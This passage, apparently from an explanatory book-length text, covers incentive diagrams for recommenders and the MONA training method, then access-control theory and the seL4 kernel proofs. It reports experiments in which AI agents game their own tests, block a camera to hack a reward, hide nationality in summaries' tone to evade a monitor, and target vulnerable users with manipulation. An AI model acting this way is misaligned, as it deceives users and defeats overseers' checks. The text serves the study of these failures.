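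The objective did not noticeably affect changes in user loyalty. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, because they consider it fair to win users over with good service. But Krueger and colleagues had counted the loss of unpredictable users as a possible harm, and in their simulation the audience usually narrowed to a single type of user. The guarantee covers only variables that someone has classified as delicate.

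### Side effects and stability

Even a random recommender changed users' interests in this simulation, because users always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed their interests faster because it showed them the same topics more often. Removing the incentive to change users' interests took away one cause of change, but the effects of exposure and repetition remained.

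Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require a third property, that a delicate state be *stable*. This means that actions not aimed at changing the state are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable delicate state to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives careless handling. Whether people's opinions are like this is a numeric question. Farquhar and colleagues say that one example of harmless-looking behaviour with bad results is enough to show that a state is unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove.

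An unstable case is easy to construct. Suppose users who still hold their original opinions click 60% of posts that happen to radicalise them and 50% of all others. A recommender that maximises predicted clicks will choose the radicalising posts and so change users' opinions, even though it gets no reward for the change.

Armstrong and Gorman raised this objection about correlated variables. In their example, a game company wants players to buy expensive items, and its algorithm matches newcomers with stronger opponents who carry a flashy, overpriced sword. The newcomers conclude that they lost because of the sword. The designers could remove the incentive to distort newcomers' ranking of the items, but the algorithm would still have an incentive to teach them that swords are useful. If the matches that teach this best also distort the ranking most, the algorithm will make the same matches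 as before.

In the discussion below the post, a researcher who co-wrote the incentive papers agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still change as a side effect. The researchers had by then renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong considered the problem more serious than "side effect" suggests, because when variables are correlated, an agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating someone.

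Designers could instead reward the recommender for keeping opinions as they are, but this would give it an incentive to stop people from changing their minds. Krueger and colleagues point out that people also change their preferences because of good arguments and evidence, and designers usually don't want to prevent that.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think independently while others try to influence them from many directions. The evidence from a real feed is mixed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among users who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm differed from those who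 did not:

| Outcome | Effect of switching to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 percentage points |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points |
| Holding a positive view of President Zelensky | −7.4 points |

Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change detectably. The less settled opinions did, so a designer who assumed that political views were stable would have been wrong about some of them. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that people kept following the conservative activist accounts the algorithm had led them to follow. The experiment measured the feed's influence on opinions, but it cannot show whether the algorithm had an incentive to influence them.

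### What the designer has to estimate

The path-specific score depends on what would have happened under a different action, which usually cannot be determined by experiment beyond a single time step. This is because some variables affect the reward both through a path the designer keeps and through one the designer cuts. Calculating the score requires both the value such a variable takes under the agent's action and the value it would take under the default action, for the same person.

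For example, suppose half of all users would return tomorrow if shown article A today, and half would return if shown the default article. Anyone who returns becomes interested in football, and later clicks on a football story if they are still using the site. Returning is part of the robust state, and interest in football is delicate. The score for article A therefore counts users who would return after article A and would also have become interested in football after the default article. This is half of all users if the same people return in both cases, and none if the two groups don't overlap. In a randomised experiment, the return rate would be 50% for each article either way, so the results could not distinguish a score of 0.5 from a score of 0.

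In a simulator, the designer can run the same simulated user through both cases. For real users, the designer needs further assumptions about how the two outcomes are related, much as the counterfactual fairness calculation depended on how a student's chances in the two groups were related. The designer also has to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when it consists of beliefs.

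Any values for Z that do not depend on the agent's action remove the incentive, even if they are poor estimates. Unrealistic values do lead to worse decisions, because the agent optimises for users unlike the real ones. The absence of the incentive can therefore be read from structure alone, but building a recommender that is also useful takes numeric knowledge.

### Measuring manipulation by language models

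A diagram doesn't indicate how strong an incentive is, so only experiments can show whether a system learns to act on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The model's replies influence the user and the user gives the reward, so the diagram has the path that the criterion describes.

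The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations with such a model would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and might conclude that the model was harmless.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects on real people. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told to use manipulative techniques. A control group read information cards instead. Participants stated their beliefs before and after, then made choices with real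 consequences, including whether to commit money.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so counting these techniques in transcripts is a poor substitute for measuring their effects. The studies also don't show whether a model would acquire such a goal in training, because the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

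## Short-horizon training with approval: testing a structural guarantee by experiment

Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks removes its incentive to change users' opinions, because changed opinions no longer affect its reward. Designers can do something similar for any agent that acts over many steps by scoring each action when the agent takes it and ignoring what happens afterward. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method and tested it. They describe the recommender as a special case.

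The method targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take one step, such as flattering a user who is about to rate the reply. Others need several steps, none of which is enough alone, such as covering a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have detected. Multi-step hacks are often harder to detect because an early step can disable the checks on later ones.

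### Two objectives and two diagrams

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards at successive steps. Ordinary training adjusts the first action to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ... up to the end of the task

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA adjusts the first action to maximise only

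r₁ + A₁

and treats every later action in the same way. A₁ is the *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule, but must not base the approval on what actually happens later. An agent trained like this can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

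```
Ordinary training:

[action 1] ---> state 1 ---> state 2 ---> state 3
                   |            |            |
                   v            v            v
              <reward 1>   <reward 2>   <reward 3>

MONA:

              <approval 1>
                   ^
                   |
[action 1] ---> state 1 ---> state 2 ---> state 3
                   |            |            |
                   v            v            v
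              <reward 1>     reward 2     reward 3
```

State 1 is the situation that action 1 produces. The diagrams leave out the later actions because we treat them as part of the environment when analysing action 1. Under MONA, rewards 2 and 3 still exist, but they have no angle brackets because they are not used to train action 1.

Farquhar and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that, at each step, an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the current state, reward and approval.

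The proof uses the path criterion from the previous section. In the first diagram, state 3 is on a directed path from action 1 to reward 3, and every other state and reward is on a similar path. In the second, the only utilities are reward 1 and approval 1, and no arrows lead from state 2 or state 3 to either of them. The agent therefore has no incentive to control later states, for any environment, reward function and overseer that fit the diagram. The proof shows only that the diagrams allow the remaining incentives, not that those incentives are always present.

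### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for long code.

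Both training methods used exactly the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted in the training of the test-writing step. To see why this matters, suppose that trivial and thorough tests both get full marks from the grader, and that the agent's program would pass all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. The experiment gave the test score a weight of 0.1, so without the length penalty and with γ at 1 the sums are:

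| | Trivial tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total that ordinary training credits to the tests | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Total that MONA credits to the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA removes this advantage but adds no incentive to write thorough tests, so the result depends on what the model already tends to write. Trivial tests are also easier to get right, so the grader might score them slightly higher.

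Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the tests they wrote themselves, but did badly on a hidden set of high-quality tests, where the MONA agents scored higher. When asked for a program that removes consecutive duplicates from a list, an ordinary agent wrote tests that used only the empty list, then a program that always returned an empty list. Agents of both kinds tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

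The theorem does not cover hacks within a single step, and this environment has one. The agent can see the tests when it writes the program, so it can list the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The length penalty of 0.002 per character removed the incentive to do this, because a 500-character program loses as much reward as it can gain by passing every test. This protection depends on the size of the penalty, and the diagram would look the same with no penalty.

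The researchers also designed the experiment to make hacking visible. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. The results therefore show that the two methods can produce different behaviour from the same rewards, but not how often agents would hack in ordinary use.

### An agent that can block the camera

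The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, has more steps and no language model. An agent moves in a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the task when it sees a box go in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera, then push both boxes in and get a total reward of nearly 2.

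For the approval, Farquhar and colleagues first computed a policy that does the task as intended. They then scored each action by how well that policy could continue from the resulting state. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the MONA team released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% |
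| Pushed in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath did not retrain these agents, so the figures are not an independent replication. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method three times and plotted the run with the highest observed reward. Two of the three ordinary runs learned to hack and one did not, so the average over all three is at most 67%. The 91.5% figure describes what happens once an agent has learned the hack through ordinary training.

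The MONA experiments also included training that looks several steps ahead, which falls between MONA and the ordinary method. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to complete the task but also more likely to hack. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared. A designer who wants a longer horizon therefore has to estimate how many steps the shortest hack takes, which is hard for a hack nobody has thought of.

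### When approval depends on outcomes

The guarantee requires that no arrow leads from later events back to the approval. Farquhar and colleagues used a third environment, in which a language model handles loan applications, to test what happens when such an arrow exists.

The agent summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. A monitor penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

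Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. They hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, an agent praised the low debt of a Welsh applicant whose income was barely above her expenses, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little money left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect their scores.

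The researchers then replaced the monitor's judgement with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval.

```
Approval from a monitor:

[summary] ---> decision ---> loan score
    |
    v
<approval>

Approval from a trial run:

[summary] ---> frozen model's decision ---> loan score

|

v

<approval>
```

Hacking returned when the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Training still looked only one step ahead, so the agent could gain nothing by cooperating with its own later self, but it could gain by influencing that frozen copy. This does not contradict the theorem, because its diagram no longer matched the system. Developers could make the same mistake less visibly by choosing among trained agents according to their total reward, much as population-based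 training did with the recommenders.

### Accurate forecasts of a faulty reward

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects good plans that the overseer does not understand |
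| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May foresee the reward from a hack without revealing that it is a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Gives up most of the benefit |
| The agent finishes the real task | Equivalent to ordinary training |

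The prediction market poses a problem for the structural argument. Traders forecast the score before the outcome occurs, so no arrow leads from the outcome to the approval. But traders who notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary will predict a high score, and the agent then earns approval for hiding it.

Another of the paper's theorems shows that if the approval perfectly forecasts the total reward still attainable, MONA produces a policy that is also optimal for ordinary training. In Camera Dropbox, a perfect forecast of the *observed* reward would give nearly 2 to an action that leads towards blocking the camera, while pushing a box straight into the hole would earn 1, so the MONA agent would hack the reward. Its diagram would be unchanged and it would still have no incentive to control later states, but it would act like an agent with that incentive because the overseer rewarded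 those actions. In the experiment, the approval came from a policy that pushes in only one box, so safety depended on the content of the forecasts as well as on the arrows missing from the diagram.

Critics of short-horizon training had made a similar point in 2020, before MONA. Given any approval function M, we can define an ordinary reward with the same best policy:

R = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

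Here s and a are the current state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. The reward R is the approval for the current action minus the discounted best approval available at the next step, so adding up future rewards recovers M. The critics concluded that a short training horizon does not by itself prevent long-term planning, since working out what the overseer will approve may require the agent to plan.

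Defenders accept the mathematics but expect people to make different mistakes when they reward outcomes than when they approve steps. A small error in an outcome reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, and training then searches for it. With step-by-step approval, a disastrous plan succeeds only if the overseer approves every step, which seems less likely if the overseer can see no good reason for some of them.

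The critics reply that to train a very capable agent, an overseer must forecast the consequences of its actions in detail, and that those forecasts can mislead the overseer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and the imagined propaganda may persuade it. An overseer that cannot foresee that much detail cannot reward plans that depend on it. Defenders answer that the overseer should be more capable than the agent, for example because other AI systems help it examine each step. Much of the dispute is about whether an overseer can judge a step well without predicting where it leads.

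The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence its overseer at the current step, so a persuasive explanation may earn approval for a bad action. In a discussion of the method, one reader objected that training would therefore produce actions that look good to the judge but achieve nothing. A member of the MONA team replied that a person is much easier to fool about the result of a task lasting weeks than about one step of it. This is plausible for small steps, but a single step can be large enough to do serious harm, so designers have to choose a step size that the overseer can evaluate.

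### The incentive in training and the policy learned

Removing an incentive from training does not remove a habit the model already has. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" from other training may pursue hacks that MONA never rewards. It might choose an action now because that action commits its later self to some goal. MONA training does not discourage this choice if the overseer finds the action as good as the alternatives.

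An accident in the loan experiment shows how strong such habits can be. In an April 2025 update, Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, described a run in which the researchers had mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty. The agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality openly, yet it still hid nationality in the tone of the summary, and the results were almost the same as before. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision, so that training could more easily teach it to use nationality covertly than to mention it.

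A model's habits can also hide an incentive. In early versions of the programming experiment, the model tried hacks so rarely that ordinary training produced safe agents too. Someone who saw only those results might have concluded that the rewards were sound.

Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training in Camera Dropbox with an agent that always hacked, to separate the effects of incentives and habits. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch, and all three runs gave similar results. MONA can therefore correct a bad habit when the agent shows it during training and better behaviour earns more approval. The experiment did not test habits that appear only after deployment.

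An agent can also complete a hack by luck. The first step may look good for other reasons, and taking it can leave the agent one step away from completing the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but it prevented them from proving that short-horizon training rules out any particular class of hacks. They give a theorem about incentives but no corresponding theorem about behaviour.

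### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually get less observed reward than an ordinary one, because MONA does not maximise the total. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Such surprises are welcome in Go because the reward is exactly right, but when the reward may be faulty, a plan the overseer does not understand could be either brilliant or a reward hack.

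MONA's loss of performance is limited, at least in theory. If the approval measures how well an expert could continue after each action, the resulting agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, so MONA can do better than imitation. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks they expected people to detect and correct. They suggested adding more monitoring first, and using MONA where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

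The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer can supply. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on sample runs. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, the other the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the difference. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

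This result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might teach it the task or bring the hack back. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking, which are easy to collect in a small grid with a known hack. MONA is meant for overseers who cannot recognise hacks and so could not label such examples.

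## Permission graphs and the seL4 kernel: proofs that hold for any program

MONA removes an agent's incentive to cause a harm. An operating system can instead make a program unable to cause it, whatever code the program contains. Computers constantly run programs their owners have never inspected, so the programs are the open parameters here. The structure is the record of which program may do what to which file, and the rules for changing that record.

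### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, write this record as an *access matrix*. It has a row for each *subject*, such as a running program, and a column for each *object*, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, because one program can have rights over another. In their example, Sam has created two files and has let Joe run one and read the other:

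| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | | | own | own |
| Joe | | | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through *commands*. A command tests whether certain rights are present and then makes a fixed series of basic changes, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. This one lets an owner share a file:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
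    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A command *leaks* a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it. A matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are intended, including Sam's gift to Joe. To judge whether a gift is wise, one therefore removes the trusted subjects, including the giver, from the matrix and checks whether the remaining subjects could spread the right further.

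It is easy to check whether a single command leaks a right from the current access matrix. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could leak one, and Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

### Why rights leakage is undecidable

The proof by Harrison and colleagues uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of instructions. Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will eventually stop. The matrix has one subject for each cell of the tape. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order, and has a right over itself named after the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell under the head also has a right named after the machine's current state.

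Suppose the tape reads W X Y Z, and the machine is in state q with its head on the second cell:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

An instruction such as "in state q on symbol X, write Y, move left and go to state p" becomes a command that checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has the rights q and X over itself. The command then deletes q and X, gives s₂ the right Y over itself, and gives s₁ the right p over itself. When the head moves past the right-hand end, another command creates a new subject and moves the "end" marker to it. At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix reproduces each of the machine's steps exactly.

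The right named after the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine stops. No algorithm can decide safety for every system, because it would also decide which machines stop, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues also encoded a machine that can imitate all others, which gave them a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide which starting matrices are safe.

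Each system is still either safe or unsafe, and people can prove particular systems safe, but no test can always finish and be both sound and complete. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but a well-known test can show that many useful grammars are unambiguous, leaving the others undecided. A sound but incomplete test would be just as useful for permissions.

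Limiting the system's size does not help much. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable, but the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Safety is also decidable if each command can make only one basic change, but a command then can't do something as ordinary as creating a file and making its creator the owner, which takes two. Harrison and colleagues call these one-change systems "not terribly realistic". In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a faulty assumption in the original analysis of them and gave a corrected proof. The Turing machine construction does not rely on that assumption.

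### Take-grant graphs

Designers can avoid undecidability by fixing the commands in advance. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) completely analysed one small set of protection rules. They were responding to stories of attackers breaking supposedly secure systems within hours, and blamed these failures on complicated interactions between simple rules.

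In the resulting *take-grant model*, an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Subjects can act and objects cannot. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, lists four rules:

- *Take*: a subject with the take right over a node can copy any right that node has.
- *Grant*: a subject with the grant right over a node can give that node any right the subject has.
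- *Create*: a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose Ann and Ben are subjects, and a cabinet holds the right to read the payroll file:

```
Ann <--take-- Ben --take--> cabinet --read--> payroll
```

Ben can take rights from Ann, but she has no rights over anybody. It may look as if rights can flow only from Ann to Ben. If Ben cooperates, however, Ann can get access to the payroll in five steps:

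1. Ben takes the right to read the payroll from the cabinet.
2. Ann creates a box over which she has take and grant rights.
3. Ben takes the grant right over the box from Ann.
4. Ben grants the box the right to read the payroll.
5. Ann takes that right from the box.

If the first arrow pointed from Ann to Ben, she could take Ben's right over the cabinet and use it without Ben doing anything. The direction of an arrow between two subjects therefore affects whose help is needed, but not whether the transfer is possible.

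Without the arrow between Ann and Ben, Ann cannot obtain the right, whatever programs the two run. Suppose we group together all nodes connected by take or grant arrows, ignoring the arrows' directions. Taking or granting a right can add a new take or grant arrow only between nodes already in the same group, and a newly created node joins its creator's group. So two separate groups never merge, and no right over an existing file can pass from one to the other.

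This grouping test is sound but not complete. If Ann and Ben can both take from a box but neither can put anything into it, they are in the same group and still cannot pass each other rights. The full theorem uses the directions to separate such cases. Call a set of subjects an *island* if take or grant arrows between them connect them all. A *bridge* joins subjects in two islands by a path, usually through objects, in one of two patterns: either take arrows that all point the same way, or take arrows leading inward from both ends to one grant arrow. A node x that does not yet have a right over y can obtain it if and only if all of these hold:

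- Some node s has the right over y.
- Some subject is s itself, or reaches s along take arrows.
- Some subject is x itself, or reaches x along take arrows followed by one grant arrow.
- A chain of islands and bridges connects these two subjects.

Each condition can be checked by searching the graph, so the test takes time proportional to the graph's size. This holds even though subjects can create any number of new nodes, which is what made the general problem undecidable. In exchange, designers can express fewer policies. For example, a take right always covers every right its target holds, so no one can grant a right to take only some of them.

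Someone can also learn what is in a file without having the right to read it. Suppose the arrow between Ann and Ben is gone, but Ben can read the payroll and write to a noticeboard that Ann can read. If he copies the payroll to the board, Ann can learn everybody's salary. The test above is still correct, because she has no right to read the payroll itself. Bishop handles such cases with a second set of rules that trace where information could go without changing anybody's rights.

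### Noninterference compares two runs

A definition from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, deals with information directly. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let w′ be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. *Noninterference* requires that, for every w and every user u in the second group,

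what u sees after w = what u sees after w′

For example, if a file did not exist at the start and Sam's commands on it do not interfere with Joe, the system must always report to Joe that the file does not exist, even after Sam has created it. The definition compares what happened with what would have happened without Sam's commands, and so resembles the definition of counterfactual fairness. A later variant, which suits operating systems better, keeps the commands and changes the secret data.

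Because of this comparison, nobody can establish noninterference by watching one run. Consider two programs that have access to a secret bit:

| | Display if the secret is 0 | Display if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 |

Program B leaks the secret and program A does not, but both display 0 when the secret is 0. A monitor that recorded every instruction's visible result during such a run would have the same log for both. By contrast, a single run is enough to expose a program that writes to a forbidden file. The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that designers cannot capture security properties simply by outlawing certain behaviours.

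The same feature causes trouble when engineers turn a specification into code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the example of a specification that only requires a public variable to become 0 or 1. A programmer may then write code that sets it to 1 if a secret variable is 0, and to 0 otherwise. Every run satisfies the specification, but the public variable reveals the secret. To prove confidentiality, Klein and colleagues had to remove from the specification every such choice whose result a user could see.

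### What the seL4 proofs establish

The graph theorems assume that something enforces the graph. In a real computer, the *kernel* does this. It is the software that runs with full control of the processor, and a single mistake in it can let a program bypass every permission. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which keeps that software small by running device drivers and most other services as ordinary programs. Programs hold *capabilities*, each of which refers to an object and lists rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them.

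In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved *functional correctness*, meaning that the kernel's C code can do only what its abstract specification allows. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks each step. The proof implies that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop or follows an invalid pointer. The proof covers every possible user program because its only model of a program is that it can change any memory it can access in any way.

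By itself this is a numeric guarantee, since it concerns the code of one particular kernel. It matters here because it means the permission graph describes the machine correctly, so what follows from the graph holds for all user programs. The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and a port to another processor.

A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. Klein and colleagues therefore report further proofs about a policy graph, in which each node stands for a group of threads and memory pages. The first proof, *authority confinement*, shows that an untrusted program never gains more authority than the policy gives it, provided the policy meets conditions similar to those of the take-grant model. In particular, no group may have grant rights over another, and the untrusted program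 must not control anything outside its own group.

The second property, *integrity*, is that a program can change only what the policy authorises. If the policy gives a program no write access to some memory, the program cannot change that memory, whatever code it runs and whatever kernel calls it makes. Confinement keeps the policy valid after each kernel call, so the argument applies to the next call, and so to the whole run.

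Confidentiality took longer. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Their threat model assumes that all user programs are malicious, work together, and know the code and configuration of the whole system. The proof needs a graph of permitted information flows, which can be computed from the permissions:

```
Permissions:        S1 --send--> S2        S2 --read--> S1

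Information flow:   S1 --> S2
```

Reading moves information against the direction of the permission arrow, so both permissions here produce a flow from S1 to S2. To check that no information flows from S2 to S1, we compare two states of the machine that look the same to S1 but may differ in any way inside S2, and let S2 run for one step from each. The resulting states must also look the same to S1. If this holds for all such pairs of states and every possible step, no sequence of steps can leak anything from S2 to S1.

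The original kernel did not meet this condition, because what other programs were doing could affect which program it ran next. The team added a scheduler that gives each group a fixed slice of time in a fixed rotation.

These are the costs of the three main results:

| Proof | Effort | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | about 20 person-years | 200,000 lines |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 7.4 person-months | 10,500 lines |
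| Confidentiality | about 41 person-months | not reported separately |

The machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem takes about 60,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. About nine of the 20 person-years spent on seL4's correctness proof went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and Klein and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a similar kernel would need six person-years. The security proofs took much less effort because the team could reason about the specification and use the correctness proof to extend the results to the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

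### What the proofs assume

Klein and colleagues name three ways in which security proofs fail: the logic is wrong, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property does not mean what people thought. A proof assistant nearly eliminates the first. For the second, the assumptions behind the seL4 results as of 2014 were these:

- *Hardware*: the processor behaves as its manual describes.
- *Unverified code*: the boot code, the hand-written assembly code and the management of caches are correct. In 2009 the boot code came to about 1,200 lines of C and the assembly code to another 600 lines, compared with 7,500 verified lines of C.
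- *Configuration*: the system starts in a state that matches the policy. The team proved that the design of its start-up program achieves this, but not that the program's C code follows the design.
- *Devices*: no device uses direct memory access, which lets it read and write memory without going through the processor's checks.
- *For confidentiality only*: all interrupts except the timer are off, no program can destroy a resource that it shares with another group, and everybody may know the schedule.

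In the plumbing analogy, direct memory access is an unplanned pipe. A network card can use it to write to the payroll file even when the policy graph has no arrow from the card to the file and the kernel enforces the graph flawlessly.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but later work removed this from the list of assumptions by checking the compiled program against the C code. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* adds that the proofs now cover more kinds of processor, including Intel's 64-bit chips. The remaining assumptions still need testing, so seL4's developers continue to run test suites. They cite a study of compilers as evidence that proofs remove the bugs they are supposed to. After six processor-years of automated testing, researchers had found no case in which the then current version of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness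 proof, produced wrong code. They had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

### Timing and speculative execution

The third kind of failure lies in how the property is defined. The confidentiality theorem treats two states as indistinguishable to a program if its registers and readable memory are the same in both. Real programs can also measure time, which the model leaves out, so the theorem does not rule out leaks through timing.

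A *cache* is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If two programs take turns on a processor, the first can fill the cache with its own data and wait. On its next turn, it times how long each piece takes to read. The slow pieces are those that the second program pushed out of the cache. They show which addresses the second program used, and those addresses may depend on a password. In the model, the first program's state is the same whichever password the second program uses, so the theorem holds even though the password leaks.

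Murray and colleagues describe another such channel in the kernel itself. A program can call the kernel just before its time slice ends. The kernel finishes the call before switching, so the next program starts slightly late and can detect the delay. They argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that designers should aim to reduce how much information gets through.

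*Speculative execution* makes these channels far more powerful. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition it has not yet computed, it guesses the outcome and continues. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in January 2018, make a processor speculatively read secret data and then recover that data by timing the cache. The proofs assume a machine model in which instructions take effect one after another and none are discarded. Integrity survives these attacks because discarded instructions never change memory, but confidentiality is lost.

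The theorem does limit which unmodelled channels can exist. Klein and colleagues point out that if the kernel read hardware state missing from the model and passed the result to a program, the specification would contain an unexplained choice and the proof would fail. The remaining storage channels must use state that the kernel never reads, such as an undocumented hardware feature.

Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser (2019), in *Time Protection*, proposed that kernels should separate programs in time as well as in memory, and built this into an experimental version of seL4. When the processor switches between groups of programs, the kernel clears the core's own caches and branch predictors, and it makes every switch take the same amount of time. It also divides the larger shared caches among the groups and gives each group its own copy of the kernel. A program that fills the cache then finds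 it in the same state when it next runs, whatever ran in between.

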